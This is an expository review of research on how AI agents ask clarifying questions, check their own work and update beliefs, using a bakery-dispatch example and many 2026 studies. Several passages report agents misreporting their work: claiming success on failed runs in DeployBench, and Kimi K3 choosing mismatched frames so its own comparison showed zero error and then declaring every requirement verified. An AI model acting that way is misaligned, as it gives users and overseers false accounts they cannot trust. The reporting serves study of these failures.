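The size of the preference is uncertain. The 95% intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol's two rates run from 42% to 63% and from 30% to 53%, and each model attempted each task only once. Twins may also be too strict a control. Vehicle 2's limit is harmless because it is 10:40, but an agent can't know that without asking, and asking was reasonable if the limit might have been 9:30. The regret calculation usually compares only the recorded value with the true one, whereas the general rule for the value of information weighs every answer the agent might receive. Some questions about twins therefore probably deserved higher scores.

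The rule against broad questions also makes the tasks harder than much real work. A bakery manager asked "is there anything unusual about this morning?" might well mention the driver. But managers can only mention limits that come to mind, and the large gap between the models' plans with and without the facts doesn't depend on how one judges individual questions.

### How people answer

Tests of this kind usually have a language model play the user, so their results depend on how realistically it answers. Tang and colleagues had 19 people act as operators in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary simulated operator did so in 7% of its replies, and its replies were longer. The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic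 simulated operator, which withheld the fact in 48% of such replies. They used this operator for the main results above.

A simulated user who freely corrects plans can hide an agent's failure to ask, because each correction supplies a fact the agent should have requested. Even a rejection without explanation shows the agent that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but revisions cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues therefore judge asking by the first plan. Final plans were only slightly worse in the sessions with people (loss of 0.117) than with the ordinary simulated operator (0.085), and the intervals overlapped. However, the participants were not experts, worked from written notes, and could see whether each plan would succeed, which a real manager often could not.

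### Asking before it is too late

Even a well-chosen question loses value if the agent asks it after acting on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this in May 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, models from late 2025 that newer versions have since replaced. Their reasoning starts from an upper limit on the value of an answer:

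V(*t*) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

Here V(0) is the value of the answer at the start of the work, V(*t*) is its value at time *t*, and C(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, an answer can help only with the rest. A misunderstood goal affects nearly everything an agent does, so answers about goals should lose value quickly. A missing input, such as the name of a data file, affects fewer steps.

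To measure the effect of timing separately from the agents' ability to ask, the researchers blocked questions and sent the missing information in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They used 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with many tools, when the goal was unclear, the success rate was 40% without the missing information, 78% when the information came after 10% of the work, 50% after 30%, and 39% after 70%. When inputs were missing, the rate was 33% without them, 46% when they came after 10% of the work, and 36% after either 30% or 50%. Supplying the inputs thus helped until about halfway, but not much.

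The sharp decline for goals rests on only 18 pairs of model and task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, information about the goal still raised success from 46% to 71% when it came 90% of the way through. This may be because programmers' tools make it easier to undo early work. Late answers about inputs and constraints also helped on these tasks, contrary to the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often that the timing of information about goals made no clear difference.

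Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models ask freely in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that questions about goals came far too late. But timing barely mattered for goals on TheAgentCompany, so these sessions don't show how much the delay reduced success. Asking more often also didn't go with succeeding more often, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%.

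### The case against asking more

Asking more questions takes up more of people's time, and an early question may concern something the agent would have found in the files a minute later. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of the tasks in the timing study, lists several kinds of excessive asking, including repeating a question, asking for information that the task already gives, and asking many questions for little improvement. Ask2Decide limits the number of messages but does not penalize excessive asking, so a plan scores the same after one question as after ten.

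Guessing also works surprisingly often. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) gave a programming agent bug reports with information removed. Without asking any questions, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs, more than half of the 41.6% it fixed with the full reports. As the number of questions increased, the success rate levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. A user can supply an error message but probably not a program's internal state.

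An assistant's questions can also make people less careful in checking its answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or finding a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones.

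People were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a new lock themselves or hire a fitter. A faulty answer could fit that choice and still miss the deadline for installation. Part of the effect may come from the answers rather than the questions, because the answers that followed questions were tailored to people's preferences. Zheng and colleagues studied the two together, as people normally encounter them. Either way, a user who has just answered several questions may be less likely to notice what the agent failed to ask about.

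An agent can often avoid interrupting someone with a question by choosing a sensible default and stating it. For example, a manager can read and correct "I have assumed that both drivers are free until noon" in a few seconds. This works only if someone reads the message before the assumption does any harm. It is a poor substitute for asking about limits on what the agent may do, since a later correction cannot undo the agent's reading of a private file.

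### What training achieves

If asking more questions is not enough, agents need to become more selective about when they ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that instructions alone did little to achieve this in tests with questions about financial tables. One ambiguous question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", where the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. Under one prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification every time. Under another, which let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

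Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards correct answers but also has separate rewards for when and how to ask. The reward for when is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, −0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear one directly. The reward for how is based on the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

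Both probabilities P come from a fixed copy of the model, so the measure doesn't change during training. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" scores low because the user may just restate the request. A specific question such as "Which period are you asking about?" scores higher because the reply makes one of the two figures much more probable.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. When trained without the reward for when to ask, it did so on only 17% of the ambiguous ones. Without the reward for how to ask, it still did so on 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test questions had the same mix, about three in five of the fully trained model's requests for clarification were still about questions that were already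 clear.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about the incomplete fault reports before the programming agent began work. They rewarded questions that were specific to the fault, that the user could answer but the report did not, and that sought the kinds of information most closely associated with success, especially error messages. The agent fixed 36.8% of the 250 faults with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three faults. CLARITI's main advantage was that it asked 41% fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

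When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% without questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. This may be too strong, because questions from a smaller version of GPT-5 were just as rarely answerable and still raised success to 29.6%. The setup also leaves out the problem of deciding when to ask, since the harness fixes the time for questions and CLARITI only has to choose them.

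In a third experiment, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a separate questioning model to agents that serve customers of a shop and an airline. An untrained questioner asked 4.2 questions per task without improving the success rate. After training with a reward for information gained, it asked 1.3, and the success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. During training, the simulated customer had to withhold details unless asked specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by asking generic ones.

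All three experiments tested the trained models with simulated users. Li, Wu and Meng acknowledge that their method assumes a cooperative user who answers accurately, and that its performance with real people remains to be studied.

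## Checking one's own work

Even with the information that one driver must be back by 10:00, the bakery's agent can still make mistakes. It may add up the driving times but leave out the time spent unloading, or the finished routes may never reach the dispatch system. To catch such errors, the agent has to check its work before it stops.

Verification means testing finished work in a way that could show it to be wrong. If the agent adds the unloading times to each route and compares the driver's return with 10:00, a bad route will show up as a return at 10:15. Some other activities look similar but often lack this property:

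- Rereading the plan may reveal a slip, but an agent that forgot about unloading will probably find the plan just as sensible the second time.
- Repeating the calculation catches random mistakes, but a wrong method gives the same wrong answer every time.
- Stating confidence after answering, as models did in some of the earlier experiments, reports an estimate without adding evidence.

A check is useful to the extent that good work passes it more often than bad work does. If both pass equally often, passing is no evidence that the work is good.

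*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter definition of verification, taken from software engineering. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that did the work, and the harness must enforce it, so the agent can't treat it as advice. By that definition, a test an agent writes for its own program is not verification. The wider definition is more useful here, because deciding what to test is part of epistemic agency.

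### What agents' checks catch

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, compared agents' checks with the true state of their work. They gave ten models the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and ran each task three times. All the models worked in Terminus-2, a simple harness whose basic prompt does not tell them to check anything. The analysis had three steps:

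1. Three language models read the record of each run and located the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. They also classified the agent's first round of checks after that point as showing an error, showing none, or giving no usable result.
2. The researchers replayed the recorded commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's own tests, which showed whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it.
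3. They compared this result with the agent's check and with the final solution.

In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It wrote a full proof and compiled it, but the compiler rejected one step. GLM-5.2 worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote the step and compiled the proof successfully.

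The agents seldom asked questions, but they checked their work after 99.53% of first solutions. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. When a check showed no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. The table gives these percentages for each model.

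| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions correct | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9 | 71.5 | 25.4 | 43.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8 | 62.8 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
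| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3 | 70.6 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Average | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

The strongest models detected a smaller share of their errors than the weakest did, probably because their errors were subtler, not because they checked less carefully. Weak models make many crude errors, such as writing a program that won't run, which almost any check will expose. The strong models were much better at fixing errors.

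The detection rate counts an error as detected if the output of a check showed it, even if the agent failed to notice, so the agent may have overlooked some of the unrepaired errors. The rate also covers only the first round of checks. Multiplying the rates for each model suggests that errors caught in that round and then repaired account for roughly three quarters of the average rise in accuracy from first to final solutions. Most of the rest presumably comes from errors that the first round missed and the agent fixed later. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs that people had checked, each of the three judging models got every label right in 77% to 87% of cases.

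### How much a passed check is worth

A passed check was weak evidence in this experiment partly because most first solutions were wrong. Let *c* be the share of first solutions that are correct. Correct solutions passed 90% of the time, and wrong ones passed about 39% of the time, since the checks caught 61%. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | pass) = 0.90*c* / (0.90*c* + 0.39(1 − *c*))

On average, *c* was about 0.32, so out of 100 first solutions, 32 are correct and 68 are wrong. The check passes 29 of the correct solutions and 26 of the wrong ones, so only about half of the solutions that pass are correct. If 80 of the 100 solutions were correct, the same check would pass 72 of them and about 8 wrong ones. About 90% of the solutions that pass would then be correct, because there would be fewer wrong solutions to check.

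These figures are approximate, because they combine averages over ten models and ignore the few checks that gave no usable result. The 80% case also assumes that the detection rate stays the same, but it was lower for better models. With GPT-5.5's rates, a solution that passed would be correct 88% of the time.

A failed check becomes weaker evidence of an error as the work improves. If 80% of solutions were correct, about two in five failed checks would be false alarms, and an agent that rewrote its work after every failed check would often be rewriting a correct solution.

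A further check is useful only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. If an agent's solution passed one check with the average rates, the probability that it was correct would be about 52%. Passing a second, independent check with the same rates would raise this to about 72%, while repeating the first check would leave it at 52%.

### Testing the wrong thing

Agents commonly test something easier than what the task requires. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an empty Linux machine, a research paper and its code, and asked them to get the code working. A hidden test then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. The five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the 51 tasks. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent itself had decided to stop, and it reported success in 60 of those 102.

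The agents in these runs had usually tested something. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran a substantial check in all 32 failed runs that they ended themselves, but they tested the wrong target, set a weaker condition than the task required or missed a requirement. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models by training relatively few parameters. It tested the method on a toy model, the test passed, and it reported success. The hidden test ran the paper's training script, which stopped because it lacked a software library that the toy model had not needed.

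The instructions contributed to this, because they told agents to run a simple test. But someone who wanted to repeat the paper's experiment would still have received an installation that couldn't run it. Agents' reports of failure were much more reliable than their reports of success. Of the 33 runs that an agent ended with a report of partial success, 32 failed. Only 74 runs passed, so among the runs that agents ended themselves, a report of success was right at most about 55% of the time. This is close to the value of a passed check in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, although the models and tasks differed.

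An agent can also start with a sensible test and change it until the work passes. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4 that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJuiwen harness. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified all the requirements. In three cases, the agent had seen a discrepancy but blamed something other than its work, such as a fault in its own test. The benchmark's grader failed all three on the item the agent had dismissed.

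One task was to design a game console chip whose video output matched a reference picture pixel by pixel. The agent did not have the picture, so it built its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. Real repairs reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. The agent then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model instead of removing the remaining difference. The mismatch fell to zero, and the agent took this as proof of a perfect match. When the harness prompted it to check every requirement again, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison and found nothing wrong, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

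Lining up two recordings in time can be legitimate, since one may start later than the other. The mistake was to treat the zero as evidence after choosing the frames that produced it, because a comparison chosen for its result can no longer show that the work is wrong.

Li and colleagues call the problem structural, because no harness shows the agent the grader's criterion and so each agent has to construct its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 also lacked the criterion in DeepSeek's harness but removed the defect and passed every test there. With only one scored run in each harness, the difference could be due to the harness or to chance.

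### Why checks share the errors of the work

When an agent writes a check for its own work, the same beliefs shape both. If the bakery's agent wrongly assumes that both drivers are free until noon, it will plan routes that end by noon and then check that they end by noon. The check could catch an arithmetic mistake, but it will miss the false assumption. In terms of Bayes' rule, a misunderstanding shared by the work and the check raises the probability that wrong work passes, sometimes almost to 1.

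*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six small models that answer questions about medical images can check answers. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then, in a fresh context, judged whether a proposed answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. To see whether the models were just lenient, the researchers had each one judge the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had produced them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced that answer itself. This comparison accounts for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general.

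When the models solved the questions again without seeing their first answers, which might have swayed their judgment, they still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. They repeated the error because they read the image in the same way.

Jin and colleagues got better results by narrowing the question. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. A fresh copy of the model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the original is kept or rejected based on what the copy finds. An early version overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The final version's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that relied on hiding the original answer. The models had at most about eight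 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may be different in leading models.

A different model may be less likely to share the error. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the gain from a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger with a checker from the same family of models, and largest with a checker from another family. By the same measure, the terminal agents' checks had a gain of about 20 percentage points (51.5% minus 31.9%), even though the agents checked their own work. A likely reason is that they could run their programs and see the results, while the models in Lu and colleagues' study could only reason about the answers.

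### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers used to argue over whether language models could correct themselves without outside feedback. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, had models criticise their own answers in words and then revise them. The same year, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to Afoud and Wu's summary of the evidence, self-checking without outside feedback lowered accuracy.

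This is now out of date as a general claim about language models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also better at judging another model's solutions. They began to find and correct errors while reasoning. Many reasoning models now write about checking without being prompted. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. They suggest that this is why a separate round of self-checking adds so little for the newer models. However, such phrases don't show that the model made a check that could have found an error.

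Reconsidering an answer can help even without special training. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes agents that solved 31 mathematical problems with tools that sometimes returned corrupted results. The corruption reduced the agents' accuracy much less when the harness made them reconsider their answers before submitting them. The errors came from the tools rather than the model's reasoning, so the model had a good chance of contradicting them when it reconsidered. The sceptics' result still seems a fair guide to cases where the model has the same misunderstanding both times and gains no new evidence.

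### Learning from a stronger model's checks

Training can improve checking, but it matters whose mistakes the model learns from. A common method trains a small model, the student, to imitate complete runs by a stronger model, the teacher. The student then learns from checks of the teacher's work, which contains different mistakes from its own. Luo and colleagues instead had the student produce a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then checked the solution, repaired any error it found and checked again. The researchers kept the successful runs and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part.

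They compared the two methods using the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each student. The table shows the percentage of TerminalBench2.1 tasks solved in one attempt.

| Student | Before training | After imitating whole runs | After imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |

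On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks outside the training data, the smallest student model's score also fell from 62.0% to 36.1% after it imitated whole runs, but only to 59.8% after it imitated checks and repairs.

Part of the improvement comes from better first solutions rather than better checking. On average, the students' first solutions became 5.5 percentage points more accurate, although the training covered only what came after them. The gain from first to final solutions grew by another 7.2 points, reflecting both better detection and better repair of errors. The method also needs a stronger teacher, so it can't by itself show how the strongest models could improve.

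### Checking the world after an action

The evidence for some errors lies outside the work. Suppose the bakery's agent enters its routes in the dispatch system and the connection fails before a confirmation arrives. If the agent enters the routes again, the drivers might receive two sets, and if it doesn't, they might receive none. The agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether the first entry went through, so it needs to check the dispatch system.

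In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) gave agents simulated tools that sometimes reported success after a failure, or failure after a success. Letting the agents check the actual state reduced wrong final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were already cautious enough to avoid such errors. Because Wang introduced the faults deliberately, the figures measure how much a check helps when a tool misreports, not how often tools misreport.

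Checking first also makes an agent less likely to repeat an action that has already worked. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, placed a layer of software between a small Gemini model and its tools. After an unclear result, this layer read the state of the system and repeated the action only if it had not taken effect. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the layer reduced the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 100%.

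These differences probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the agent without the layer was instructed to retry failed calls without checking. There were only 25 runs of each kind, and the researchers wrote the checks by hand for two simulated tasks. In a real system, a check can mislead if it reads the state before an update is visible.

### Checks the agent cannot overrule

A harness can also test an action before it takes effect and block it if the test fails. A programmer writes the test and is unlikely to share the agent's particular mistake, and the agent can't explain the result away.

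*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a tool that inspects commands before an agent runs them. The tool checks that the syntax is valid, that the named program exists and that the program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relies on incomplete help pages. A harness could therefore block commands that fail either of the other two checks, which caught half of the errors, and only warn about doubtful options.

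Four fifths of the commands in this test were invalid, far more than a competent agent would write. If only 5% were invalid, about two thirds of the program's alarms would be false. That may still be acceptable, because the agent only has to try again after a false alarm, while a bad action can do damage that nobody notices. In a related test by Althoubi, edits that specified which lines to replace silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time when it had shifted by a single line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed visibly when there was no exact match, so the agent could try again.

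The pilot study by Afoud and Wu suggests that simple binding checks can also help agents that search for answers. A small model without checks answered none of five difficult questions and kept searching until it reached a limit. With checks written as ordinary program code, it answered four and declined the fifth. But this version also blocked identical repeated actions, and that rule alone might have kept the model from searching until it reached the limit.

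Binding checks cover only what someone has written down. Althoubi's program would stop a command with a misspelled option but allow a valid command that deletes the wrong folder, because it has no information about what the agent was supposed to do. The bakery's dispatch system could refuse any route without a return time, but it would accept a return at 10:15 unless someone had entered the driver's limit.

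## Changing a belief when the evidence changes

A check that exposes an error is useful only if the agent then changes its mind. How far it should do so again follows from Bayes' rule, here in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the belief is true) / P(evidence if the belief is false)

Statisticians call the fraction the Bayes factor. Suppose the bakery's agent is 90% confident that a driver is free until noon, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then finds that this driver signed out before 10:00 on each of the last four Tuesdays. If that pattern is 18 times as probable for a driver with a morning limit as for one without, the Bayes factor is 1/18. The odds fall to 1 to 2, so the agent's confidence should drop to 33%. Suppose instead that the manager asks the agent "Are you sure?", and that the manager asks this equally often about good and bad plans. The Bayes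 factor is then 1, so the agent should remain 90% confident.

An agent can make two opposite mistakes here, and language models make both. They keep a belief despite evidence like the sign-out records, and they give one up because of a question like the manager's.

### Calculating and judging

Recent reasoning models can do the arithmetic needed to update a belief, so it is not the main obstacle. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on fictional classes of protein and fictional experiments, linked by random probabilities, so that the models could not rely on memory. It compared the models' beliefs after each result with the correct ones. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models computed the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the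 correct answer even on problems with no exact formula.

These problems supplied the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. Outside such tests, an agent usually has to judge how probable a result would be if its belief were true and if it were false. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment with 96,000 problems built from published biology. For example, a model might be asked whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells, then shown up to 16 results from related experiments. Half of the hypotheses are true.

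Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually changed their probabilities in the right direction but by too much, and their forecasts scored no better overall than a constant forecast of 50%. A result that doubles a model's odds should, on average, double the actual odds that the hypothesis is true, but the actual increase was smaller. In the drug experiments, models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, and too much to summaries of the whole genome, which are only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

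### Holding on to a belief

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how scientific agents treat evidence, found that they often ignore it. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required testing rival hypotheses about, for example, which ions a solution contained. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B in one of two simple harnesses.

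To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 traces, the written records of runs. It marked steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and drew links between steps that depended on each other. The links revealed several patterns:

- In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
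- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it.
- In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.
- In 7%, it used several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The model wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. It then attributed the discrepancy to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

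These percentages are shares of traces that contain a pattern. Agents ignored some evidence in 68% of traces, which does not mean they ignored 68% of their evidence. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it does not measure how often agents revise a belief when evidence contradicts it. An agent whose first hypothesis is right may have no reason to update it. Unused evidence was most common, at 82% of traces, in tasks that mainly followed a procedure, where many results may not call for a change of belief.

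Evidence counts as ignored if the labelling model drew no link from it to a later step, so a link the labeller missed can look like a failure by the agent. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but judging existing labels is a weak test of whether any are missing. An agent's written reasoning may also not show what drove its answer. All three models were already old by late 2026, so the rates may differ for current ones.

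*DERELAB* (2026), a newer test, measures models' beliefs through direct questions. A model receives new information and has to answer whether a conclusion still follows, and whether the information strengthens it, weakens it or has no effect. Models showed significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models often recognised that new information weakened a conclusion but still affirmed it. A weakened conclusion can still be right, so these answers don't always conflict, but the pattern resembles the run with the isopropyl ester.

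### The model's share and the harness's share

Ríos-García and colleagues also analysed how much of an agent's success depends on the model and how much on the harness. They first gave each model questions that tested the knowledge and reasoning needed in each domain, and estimated its abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

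Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers then used these abilities, along with the task's domain and breadth, the harness, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions, to predict how often agents succeeded. Of the variation this analysis explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, domain and breadth for 30.1%, the harness for 1.5%, and the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

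The paper concludes that better harnesses alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning, but this analysis supports a narrower claim. It measures success at tasks, not how agents treat evidence, and the 1.5% reflects the difference between two simple harnesses. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, while the other uses a structured format for tool calls. Neither was designed to make an agent record its hypotheses or respond to contrary evidence, so the figure can't show how much a harness designed for that would help.

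In another experiment, the harness started agents on a task by replaying part of an earlier run on it, including the tool calls. It replayed either the first one or two steps or nearly the whole run. In the procedural domains, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, or plan the synthesis of a compound, only a nearly complete successful run helped. Such a run contains most of the work and perhaps the answer, so on these tasks a good start did little to improve what the agents did next. However, the reported results are success rates, which don't directly show whether the agents used evidence any better.

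### Answering because the data look professional

The opposite failure is to be moved by evidence that has no bearing on the question. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models questions that no available evidence could settle, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. A model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Since a search could not reveal the future, the right choice was to decline. The share of answers depended heavily on the data in the prompt:

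- With the bare question, models answered 6.5% of the time.
- With the current price and one earlier price, they answered 14.8% of the time.
- With a full panel of technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes, they answered 54.0% of the time.
- With a full panel for a different asset, they answered 3.5% of the time.

To test whether the full panel contained a faint but real signal, Aggarwal ran a second experiment on 24 events. One version of the panel kept the true prices but took six indicators from an earlier date. Another took every number from other dates, so only the asset's name was true. The table shows how often models answered, in per cent.

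| Data in the prompt | All twelve models | Three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Short panel with two indicators | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Full panel, true | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| Full panel, false indicators | 38.3 | 51.4 |
| Full panel, all numbers false | 36.8 | 40.3 |

False panels had about the same effect as true ones, so the models were not responding to a genuine signal. But the effect comes almost entirely from the three Claude models. Of the other nine, three answered nearly every time regardless of what the panel contained, four never answered (though one mostly produced unreadable output), and two responded weakly.

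The 54.0% figure also overstates the problem, because it counts every answer, even a probability of 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the figure falls to 7.5%. As the data increased from none to a full panel, the average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The panel therefore barely changed the models' stated beliefs but strongly affected whether they answered. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is a failure of control more than of monitoring. The answers still did harm, because they were less accurate on average than answering 50% every time would have been.

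### Giving way to insistence

A user who objects without giving a reason also provides little evidence. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones.

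Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let *a* be its initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

A challenge raises a model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. A model with the same *c* and *k* but an initial accuracy of 85% would have lost about 5 points.

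The gain probably came more from reasoning than from the challenge. The models had to give their first answers without reasoning, so the reply was their first chance to work through the problem.

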